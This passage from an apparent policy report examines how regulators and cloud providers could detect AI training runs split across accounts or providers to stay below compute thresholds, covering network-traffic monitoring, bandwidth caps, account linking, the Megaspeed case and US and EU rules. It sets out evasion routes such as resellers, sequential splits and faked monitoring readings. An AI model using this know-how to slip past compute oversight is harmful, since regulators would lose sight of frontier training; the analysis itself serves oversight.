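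| Work on the two machines | Traffic between them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB per second, continuously |
| DiLoCo training | None most of the time, with spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB per second |
| Answering text prompts | About 10 kB per second on average |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB per second |

DiLoCo cut total network traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitoring software still flagged the training run, because it raised an alert for either sustained bursts above 1 megabyte per second or more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Inference stayed below 1 megabyte per second except when the machines loaded a model at the start, although image generation came fairly close to that limit.

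The replicas in this test sent updates without strong compression and shared a cluster with no other tenants. The threshold suits links between machines inside a cluster, where inference needs hardly any communication. But at the edge of a cloud, it would flag many ordinary customers, since the thousand-chip chatbot service in the earlier example could send 400 megabytes per second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the readings are trivial to fake, because their software runs on the machines of the company it is supposed to monitor. As with telemetry, this matters less to a cloud provider, which can measure its tenants' traffic on its own network equipment.

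### Limiting traffic instead of interpreting it

A regulator could also slow split training by restricting how much data leaves each group of chips. Rahman's simulator suggests that this would work if anyone could enforce it. With 100 megabits per second at each small site, the hardware to reach 10^25 FLOP would cost about $31 million. The cost rises to $119 million at 30 megabits per second and to $2.8 billion at 10. But Rahman rejects a general cap on internet speeds, because it would have to slow household connections to far below their current speeds.

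Bandwidth limits inside a known data centre would not affect households. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes dividing a data centre into pods of about 128 chips. Chips in the same pod could communicate at 400 gigabits per second or more, while the connection between pods might be as slow as 1 megabit per second. Each pod could still run a finished model, because only text would need to enter and leave the pod. Training across pods would be extremely slow, since sending one uncompressed update of the 100-billion-parameter model at 1 megabit per second would take more than 18 days.

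The aim is to make large training runs take perhaps 100 times as long, not to prevent them. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing any code, data or weights. A physical switch could turn on the fast connection every couple of days so the operator could load a new model.

How long such limits would remain effective depends on how much more network traffic training needs than inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, requires about 100,000 times as much traffic between groups of chips as running it does. Synchronising every 500 steps would reduce that to 200 times as much, and compression like Covenant-72B's could, in theory, remove most of the remaining gap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that further advances might bring training traffic below their limits, and they did not test reinforcement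 learning, which consists largely of inference.

However, small pods create a different problem for the developer. The 11,000 chips needed for the Llama run would fill 86 pods. If each pod held one replica, the run would have far more replicas than public experiments have tested, and averaging many replicas was the largest source of lost efficiency in Rahman's estimates. A limit on traffic between pods can therefore be useful even if compressed updates fit within it.

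AI companies already have a reason to restrict outgoing traffic, because model weights are so large that stealing them over a slow connection would take a long time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures, which protect models that reach the company's third AI safety level, include limits on outgoing traffic.

Discouraging distributed training and preventing weight theft require different bandwidth limits. Scher and Thiergart note that a transfer time of 10 hours might be enough to discourage distributed training, which repeats the transfer many times, but not theft, which needs only one copy. For the 200-gigabyte model, 10 hours corresponds to about 44 megabits per second. A thief could also compress the weights more severely, perhaps to one bit per parameter, and repair some of the damage with further training. A developer in the middle of a run would lose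 time making those repairs.

Anthropic's egress limits, which guard against theft, show that a developer can restrict the traffic leaving its systems and still run a business. But Anthropic sets these limits itself, and a developer that wanted to split a run could raise its own. The limit would constrain the developer only if someone else controlled it, such as the cloud provider that rents out the cluster.

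## Linking accounts by identity, ownership and billing

A cloud provider also keeps commercial records of who signed each tenant's contract, who pays, and how many chips the provider supplied. It can use these records to link accounts that exchange hardly any data, such as those used one after another in a sequential split.

### What a customer leaves on file

Heim and colleagues surveyed what large and small providers collect about their customers. Providers typically hold legal names, email addresses, phone numbers, identity documents, bank and card details, and tax numbers. They also log each connection's IP address, time zone, language and device type. Contracts and invoices record the hardware ordered and the hours used. Heim and colleagues say customers can falsify much of the identity information.

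Several of these items can tie two accounts together, though each match also has an ordinary explanation.

| Item in common | What it suggests | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax number or bank account | One company pays for both | A parent company pays its subsidiaries' bills |
| Payment card | One person or team pays for both | A consultant pays on behalf of several clients |
| Login device | The same people run both | A contractor works for two customers |
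| IP address | Both work from the same place | The customers share an office building or a university network |
| Registered address or company secretary | The same people may control both | A business services firm registers companies for many clients |
| Start dates and chip orders | Both follow one plan | New chips became available that week |

A provider would want several matches before treating two accounts as one customer, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a thousand would produce about 500 false links. The errors also spread, because software that links A to B and B to C will put all three in one group. The 20 largest tenants form only 190 pairs, so the same test would usually make no mistakes among them.

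### Anthropic's 24,000 accounts

Linking of this kind has worked on a large scale, though not against a training run. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic believes the companies wanted the answers to train their own models, but any such training happened on computers that Anthropic couldn't observe.

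Some of Anthropic's evidence was the kind that any cloud provider holds. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent traffic in identical patterns and coordinated their timing. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched the metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms.

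Anthropic could examine the requests themselves, and it describes near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. A compute provider would normally have only the payments, addresses and timing.

The accounts were also small, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each, and easy to replace. When Anthropic banned one, another took its place. An account that rents thousands of accelerators is much harder to replace in the middle of a run, because somebody has to find the chips and sign another contract.

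The disclosure gives no estimate of how many accounts Anthropic missed or linked by mistake, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

### Account holders and beneficial owners

Checking an identity document confirms that an account holder is who it claims to be, but two companies can both pass that check honestly and still be controlled by the same person. A full know-your-customer (KYC) check also covers the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the account holder.

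To find a common owner, an investigator follows each company's chain of shareholders upwards until the chains meet. The investigator also needs a rule for deciding how large a stake matters. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published such a rule for its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The rule extended the list's restrictions to any firm in which listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or through other firms. For example, it would cover a firm in which two listed companies hold stakes of 30% and 20%. The bureau suspended the rule that November for a year.

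A percentage test is quick to apply once the shareholdings are known, but it can miss control exercised through a loan, a contract or a manager who owns no shares. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses a broader test, requiring overseas data centres to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by persons in certain countries.

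Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing enhanced due diligence from finance, where a bank might commission an intelligence report on a risky customer and its beneficial owners. Such reports are affordable if limited to the few customers who can rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, though they would be excessive for someone renting a single chip.

### Who stands behind Megaspeed

It can be hard to establish who controls a company, as in the recent case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore firm that calls itself a specialised cloud provider. US officials suspect that Megaspeed passed restricted NVIDIA chips to China. An investigator looking for the owner of a suspicious cloud account could face the same obstacles, although this case is not about a split training run.

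The company register lists another Singapore company, Swiftdata, as the owner of all of Megaspeed's shares, and the two have the same sole director (Liang, 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*). Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023, when it took its present name and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Swiftdata acquired it that November. Megaspeed's total assets grew from US$32.9 million in 2023 to almost US$3 billion in 2024.

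Liang visited Swiftdata's registered address and found an interior design firm there. The firm's co-founder said that it had been the sole occupier for more than four years and that he didn't know Swiftdata or Megaspeed. The design firm has the same company secretary as both companies. If the co-founder is right, a program that matched addresses and secretaries would have wrongly linked his firm to a buyer of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

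The Singapore government's findings go beyond the register. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, as Megaspeed's former chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers". According to Liang, she was a director only from March to November 2023, but The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that she was still chief executive when US agents interviewed her in June 2025.

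Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. She received a warning, and Singapore barred her from returning.

The central claim, that Megaspeed diverted chips, remains an allegation. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the US put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, while both countries' investigations continued. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" of diversion, and points out that the rule contains no statement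 that a diversion occurred.

Megaspeed has said inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by NVIDIA found no violations, and NVIDIA has called the claims "debunked", according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed has since said it is examining its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

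Financing can also provide a lead on who controls the chips. Corporate records obtained for *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment and other assets to Apex, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to profit if NVIDIA's shares fell, alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. The pledge establishes a financial connection, but it doesn't show how much money passed through it or who decided what the chips were for.

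Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed began in February 2025 and was still open 21 months later. The police needed records from several other countries, and the ministry complains that the US server maker Supermicro gave only limited cooperation. Six consecutive 100-day training runs could have finished in that time. Tracing owners afterwards may support a penalty, but a provider that hopes to stop a run has to ask who owns the customer before it provides the chips.

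### From chip-hours to operations

Once a provider has linked some accounts, it can add up their bills. The largest number of operations that a bill could represent is

C_max = A × 3,600 × P

Here A is the number of accelerator-hours, 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. An H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second at the usual training precision, so it can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, or 1.4 × 10^18 at 40% utilisation. At that utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million accelerator-hours, or 29,000 H100s running for 100 days.

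| Size of run | Fewest H100 chip-hours possible | Chip-hours at 40% utilisation | Cost of the latter at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 million | 7 million | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 28 million | 70 million | $140 million |

The $2 price is illustrative, since rental prices change with supply and contract length. At $3, the larger run would cost $210 million.

A provider can use the second column to rule customers out. A tenant that used 2 million H100 chip-hours, for example, can't have performed 10^25 FLOP at that precision. The calculation also makes splitting less effective. Each of the four accounts in the divided Llama run performs about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold, but pays for 6.6 million chip-hours, enough for up to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that questioned every customer whose maximum exceeded 10^25 FLOP would question all four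 without having linked them. To keep every account's maximum below that level, the developer would need ten accounts instead of four.

Such a rule would also catch many customers who aren't training models. A company running a moderately popular chatbot, for example, might rent 320 H100s for a year, which comes to just over 2.8 million chip-hours. An H100 also performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so 10^25 FLOP could take as few as 1.4 million chip-hours. To allow for developers who train with 8-bit numbers, the provider would have to halve its chip-hour limit and question even more customers.

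The bill doesn't show how fast the chips actually ran, what kind of work they did, or whether they ran at all, because a tenant usually pays for reserved chips even when they sit idle. The number of hours billed is a better guide than the amount charged, since large customers negotiate discounts and may pay partly with credits.

### How banks find divided deposits

Banks have long added up payments that customers split. If a US bank knows that the three $9,000 deposits in the earlier example came from the same person on the same day, it must report the total, even if each deposit was made at a different branch. The same deposits spread over three days trigger no automatic report. Banks therefore run software that looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated deposits just below $10,000, several people paying cash into one account, or more cash than a customer's business should produce.

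Each match raises an alert, and an analyst compares it with what the bank knows about the customer. A busy restaurant, for example, might well take in $9,000 a day. If the analyst finds no good explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The law bars the bank from telling the customer about the report.

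When the deposits go to three different banks, none of them sees the total. FinCEN can connect the deposits if the banks have reported them. US law also lets banks voluntarily share suspicions of money laundering with one another, and protects them from lawsuits when they follow the rules. Investigators can also give FinCEN a suspect's name, and FinCEN then asks financial institutions across the country whether they have dealt with that person.

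Cloud companies could copy parts of this. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the Commerce Department, proposed that providers share information about customers approaching a compute threshold. To avoid revealing their customer lists to competitors, providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists share and keeps the rest secret. A provider would learn only that its near-threshold customer was also a large customer elsewhere.

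If a developer used a different company name at each provider, and the lists contained only names, the intersection of the lists would be empty. Providers would first have to trace the beneficial owners and compare those. Comparing only customers near the threshold also fails if the developer has used many accounts. If a run just above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP were split equally across twenty accounts, each account would use only about 5% of the threshold.

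Heim and Egan also propose reporting that wouldn't identify customers. Every six months, providers would tell the government how much computing they had sold to each region. A sharp rise in below-threshold use by customers in one country might be a sign of structuring, but ordinary growth in demand would produce a similar rise. An agency could use these totals to decide which countries to examine, but not to identify suspicious customers.

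Banks' results are a reason for modest expectations. Most alerts have innocent explanations, which is why large banks employ so many people to review them. A report that a bank files is still only a suspicion, and the bank often never hears whether it helped an investigation. The system catches some offenders, since prosecutors do convict people of structuring deposits, but nobody knows what share because undetected deposits don't appear in the figures.

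Split compute purchases are much larger and fewer than structured bank deposits. A tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $14 million at the assumed price, while a structured deposit may be $9,000. A provider can have a specialist spend several days on each buyer of that size, which no bank could do for every cash deposit. The compute also takes weeks or months to deliver, and Heim and Egan stress that a provider can restrict or shut off access at any stage. The provider can therefore question a customer during the run and stop the work if the answers are poor.

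Having few large customers makes automatic detection harder for cloud providers. Banks can tune their detection software on enormous numbers of ordinary transactions and on past convictions, but a cloud provider has perhaps a few dozen tenants large enough to matter, each with its own needs, and few if any confirmed split runs to learn from.

Amounts just below the limit are also harder to recognise for compute than for cash. A bank counts cash exactly, so a series of $9,000 deposits looks odd. A 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP piece of a training run might take 5.3 million H100 chip-hours at 50% utilisation or 8.9 million at 30%, and neither number looks odd on an invoice. For large compute customers, having a person ask questions is likely to be more useful than pattern-matching software.

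### Resellers, subsidiaries and shared accounts

Resellers are the hardest case for these methods. Suppose a developer rents the computing power for a quarter of the Llama run through each of four resellers that all use the same cloud company. The cloud company verifies that the resellers are genuine businesses and traces them to four unrelated owners. Their bills are large, but so are those of any reseller with many clients. The checks all work as intended, but none of them reveals the developer's name. Only the resellers know it, so the cloud company would have to require them to identify their own customers and pass on the names of the largest.

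Software could also mistake a reseller's unrelated clients for a single customer, because they may share a payment method or network address. Anthropic describes one reselling network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with those of other customers. Linking all those accounts to the network would identify the reseller, but it wouldn't show which client sent which requests.

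Ownership tracing works better for subsidiaries, if the investigator does more than check names against a blacklist. Kenyon (2026), in *For Compliance Teams*, relays a CBS News report about US-based NVIDIA partners with Chinese owners. One was a California company that changed its name after the US blacklisted its parent, so a search for the new name alone could have found no match. Some of these firms also leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia, which put another company between the original buyer and the final user.

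Blacklists also go out of date. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) observes that procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the relevant firms. A provider can look for new intermediaries without a list, because a company with a short history and a sudden demand for chips stands out. Megaspeed's assets, for example, grew almost ninetyfold in a year.

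After finding a common parent, the provider would still have to ask it which jobs belong to the same run, then check the answer against chip activity and traffic.

A shared research account presents the opposite difficulty, because one account covers many independent users. Identity and ownership checks correctly trace the account to the university but don't distinguish the users within it. The individual orders are more informative. If the fifty research groups in the earlier example shared one account and each trained its model in 100 days, the account would have fifty orders of about 70 H100s each. Training one model with the same total compute in a single cluster would require about 3,700 H100s at once. A provider can distinguish these cases using only the orders, unless the fifty groups are running replicas of one model.

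A developer might also pose as a research group to attract less attention. Anthropic says that the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts were educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it has tightened its checks on all three. Posing as a research group works better for small users than for large ones, since few university departments could explain a bill for several million chip-hours.

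## What the law makes cloud providers check and report

For most customers, no US law requires a cloud company to trace the customer's owners or add up its bills. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in June 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that US cloud providers had no binding duty to verify who their customers were or to share what they knew with the government. CNAS thinks providers probably know something about their largest customers anyway, but doesn't consider that a substitute for fixed checks and reports.

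Five months later, the United States required data centres to examine some of their customers. The requirement comes from export law and is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad without a licence. It affects split training runs only incidentally.

### Rules for developers and a vetoed rule for clouds

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 place their duties on the developer. A developer that splits a run among four cloud companies still has to notify the European Commission, but the cloud companies don't have to report anything, so disclosure depends on the party with a reason to hide the run.

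SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have placed duties on operators of very large computing clusters when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's work. These duties would have begun only when one customer used that much computing power at one operator, so a developer with smaller orders at several companies would not have triggered them at any of them.

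### The proposal of January 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed broader requirements. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Cloud companies would also have had to tell the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

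The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was poorly suited to split runs. Its provisional test required both a large enough run and a large enough cluster in a single data centre, so a run spread over several sites could fail the second condition even if everyone involved knew its total size. The Commerce Department could have replaced the test but never did.

The customer checks were more promising because they applied to resellers. In the earlier example of a developer renting through four resellers, any foreign reseller would have had to collect the names of the developer and the owners behind it. The checks would still have left out US customers, and the proposal did not require rival cloud companies to compare their files.

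President Trump removed the basis for the training reports when he rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The department could have continued with the customer checks, because they were based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021 to counter foreign hackers who rent US servers. The checks were still not binding when CNAS described the gap in June 2026.

### Renting what a company may not buy

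Export controls had a gap that let a company use a chip over the internet even if it could not legally receive that chip. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, traces the gap to January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. The bureau repeated this view in 2014.

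The gap became more obvious as the rules on buying chips grew stricter. On 31 May 2026, the bureau confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips also covers the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a US licence to buy H100s, but not to rent them from a local data centre.

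The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the phrase that a recent executive order uses in place of "artificial intelligence".)

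The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will judge applications case by case rather than ban these shipments outright.

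The licence formally covers the chips, not the rental, but the rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre in Singapore buys chips for local customers and later rents a significant amount of that capacity to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that this applies even to someone who played no part in the original sale.

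Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year or two. The bureau also makes claims about whether earlier rentals of this kind were legal, but Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

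### Twelve million units of processing performance

A significant amount means more than 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance", or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The trigger is therefore 12,000,000 / 15,800, or about 760 H100s. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long. For NVIDIA's newer B200, which is rated at about 36,000, the trigger is roughly 330 chips.

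A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. At 40% utilisation, it would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. A quarter of the Llama run would stay below the European compute threshold, but its cluster of about 2,750 H100s would be 3.6 times the trigger in the export rule.

TPP measures speed, however, not the amount of work done. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week is above the trigger, while one that rents 700 for three years is below it, although the second could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The trigger also applies regardless of what the chips are doing. A large chatbot service counts as much as a training run, because the bureau says it wants to control computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models.

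### How the rule adds up divided orders

Whether a divided order stays below the trigger depends on which capacity the rule adds together. The rule's basic unit is the data centre, but according to Morrison Foerster it also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". These data centres can be far apart, because a digital link is enough.

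It is less clear whether the rule counts different customers together. The bureau's summary refers to data centres that supply "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, while its more detailed description refers to access for "an entity". The two law firms' paraphrases also differ, with Morrison Foerster using the plural and Wiley the singular.

Suppose five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s in one data centre, for a total of about 15.8 million TPP. The data centre needs a licence only on the plural reading. That reading would be much better at catching structuring, because the operator would only have to recognise that the customers are Chinese, not that they are working together.

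The table shows how the rule applies to a Chinese developer that needs 11,000 H100s, the number used in the Llama run. This assumes that each data centre's operator knows where its customers are headquartered.

| How the developer divides the order | TPP | Does the rule require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Four accounts in turn, each using all 11,000 chips | 174 million each | Yes, for every account |
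| Four data centres at once, 2,750 chips each | 44 million each | Yes, at every site |
| Twenty accounts in one data centre, 550 chips each | 8.7 million each, 174 million together | Yes on the plural reading; on the singular, probably only if the operator knows that they belong to one company |
| Many linked data centres, each below the trigger | 174 million together | Yes |
| Many unlinked data centres, each below the trigger | Under 12 million each | Apparently not |

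The rule's limit on capacity catches the first case, a sequential split, because each account still has to rent the whole cluster. This is useful because network traffic is a weak sign of such splits.

The last two rows depend on what "linked" means. Two regions run by the same cloud company could well qualify. Two data centres run by competitors probably don't, even if a tenant's replicas in both exchange updates over the internet, because the definition describes how the facilities are networked. If regulators decided that the tenant's traffic did link them, each company would still need to know about the other's customer before it could calculate the total.

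Morrison Foerster says key issues for the industry to raise with the bureau include the threshold and the method of adding up use. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider serving the affected customers separately. Doing so would make it much easier to count what those customers use.

### What a data centre must find out

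The rule applies to anyone with "knowledge" of how the chips will be used. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids the facts can be treated as knowing them. The bureau also requires "robust due diligence", which includes the ownership checks mentioned earlier.

The operator of a data centre outside the United States therefore has to find out where each large customer has its headquarters, who its ultimate parent is, and how much capacity it uses. In some cases the operator also needs to know what the capacity is for, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users. Detecting training wouldn't show whether a customer qualifies for this exemption, since companies train recommender systems too.

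The data centre does not have to find out how many operations a job performs, whether the job is training, or which other jobs belong to the same run. Officials might still detect a Chinese developer's divided run, because every licence application goes to the same bureau. If four data centres in different countries applied for licences to serve subsidiaries of one Chinese company, officials could compare the applications, which the data centres could not do. This would work only if the data centres identified the parent correctly and applied honestly. Establishing who controls a company can take investigators many months, as the Megaspeed case shows.

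The Bureau of Industry and Security's 50% ownership rule for blacklisted companies is of little help for now, because *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027.

The remote-access rule has a wider gap for enforcing a compute threshold, because it tests only where the customer is headquartered. If a US developer split a run to avoid SB 53, the rule would not require any data centre to ask about it. The rule also does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a US data centre, because export law governs chips that leave the country or that change hands or uses abroad.

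The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher risk there that someone will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption covers only chip shipments, so a US cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent a significant amount of capacity to a Chinese customer.

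### Bills in Congress

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a wide margin. The bill would add remote access to the law behind US export controls, so that the Commerce Department could regulate who uses a chip over a network as well as who it is shipped to. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

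The November rule already does some of what the bill would do, by attaching conditions to the chips. The bill would give the department a firmer legal basis, and perhaps a way to cover rentals inside the United States. It would not itself require cloud companies to identify their customers, add up their orders or report training runs. The department would have to write those duties into later rules.

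*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, describes three broader proposals to regulate frontier AI that were also before Congress in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Their main measures concern models and their developers. For example, the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

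Evaluators working inside a developer might notice a split run more easily than a cloud company could, because the developer has records of the whole run. But the evaluators would have to be there already, and a developer that kept all its known runs below the threshold might never be assigned any. A duty on cloud companies would not depend on the developer coming forward.

### Europe and Malaysia

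The European Union regulates AI developers strictly but doesn't require cloud companies to look for large training runs. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, but this power doesn't cover a company that only rented out the chips. EU cybersecurity law requires cloud companies to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, but a customer training a model on chips it has paid for doesn't count as an incident.

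From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act makes moving between clouds easier by banning cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers, including for data transfer. This hardly changes the cost of a sequential split, because moving Llama's 810 gigabytes of weights costs only about $73 at a typical list price of 9 cents per gigabyte.

Malaysia, which hosts many of the data centres that the US is worried about, has concentrated on the chips themselves. Since July 2025, anyone exporting advanced US-made AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has needed a permit and has had to give the authorities 30 days' notice. The permit is meant to stop chips being passed on to other countries. It doesn't apply when the chips stay in a Malaysian data centre and a foreign company uses them over the internet.

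US law, not Malaysian law, therefore requires a Malaysian data centre to check for Chinese customers. The US has no inspectors with a general right to enter the building, but it can refuse the operator new chips or blacklist it. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. These are strong incentives to comply for an operator that expects to keep buying American chips, but weaker ones for a company set up to complete a single project.

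European regulators have the opposite problem, because they have a rule about the total computation used to train a model but no equivalent source of information about who is renting the chips. Neither system would routinely reveal that a European or American developer had split a training run across several cloud providers.

### Whether to leave cloud access open

The main argument for restricting access is that a ban on shipping H100s to Shanghai achieves much less if a Chinese company can train a model on 10,000 of them in Malaysia. The bureau warns that rented computing power could support weapons development and cyber-espionage. CNAS argues that China's AI companies are short of computing power and that US clouds could supply it.

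Supporters of open access reply that renting is safer than selling, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip but not a sold one. There is also a commercial argument that customers who can't rent American chips may turn to Chinese ones, which would help Chinese chipmakers grow and leave US companies with less income and influence.

US policy on chip sales complicates the argument from consistency. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews applications to sell certain advanced chips to China itself, provided the buyers have adequate security procedures. Some Chinese companies may therefore be allowed to own chips in China, where no American provider can switch them off.

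Much of the disagreement depends on what providers know. The ability to cut off a customer is valuable only if the provider knows who the customer is and roughly what it is doing. Before November 2026, no binding US rule required providers to find this out, so the case for open access relied on checks that companies could skip. That case would be considerably stronger if providers verified customers' identities and reported large orders.

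Restrictions can also make detection harder. A Chinese developer that is allowed to rent openly has little reason to hide its identity, and its orders appear in the provider's records under its own name. If the bureau refused nearly every licence, developers who still wanted American chips would have to use intermediaries, and the records would become less reliable. Officials would learn more by granting a licence on condition that the data centre reports the customer's total use than by refusing it.

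The bureau hasn't yet shown how it will decide, because it only began accepting applications under the rule in November. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November if the US acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia may then have to choose between displeasing the US, which supplies their chips, and China, where many of their customers come from.

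## The argument that split runs can be detected

Neither American nor European law requires anyone to combine chip orders, traffic and customer records to look for split runs. Seferis and Fist propose a scheme that would require this, and they conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". They reach that conclusion by argument alone, without testing the scheme on a cloud company's records or even on a simulated split run, so its detection and false-positive rates have not been measured.

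### Five premises

The argument starts from five assumptions about cloud companies and their customers:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run, because the equipment costs so much to buy and run.
2. Those companies can record the size, speed and data traffic of each job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They can report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to one another or to a central regulator.
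5. A developer wants to finish a frontier model within a reasonable time, which means about 18 months at most.

The fifth premise sets the scheme's goal. Seferis and Fist think it is infeasible to stop a determined developer from ever training a frontier model. They want to make secret training take three years or more, by which time other developers would have moved ahead and regulators would have had time to react. By design, the scheme would not catch a developer willing to train that slowly.

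### Sorting jobs by size

The first algorithm classifies a customer's jobs. If the customer declares that a job is training, the algorithm labels it as training. For any other job, it compares three numbers with preset limits: the total operations the job's hardware could perform, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between the machines.

| Limits the job reaches | Label |
|---|---|
| All three | Training |
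| One or two | Potentially training |
| None | Non-training |

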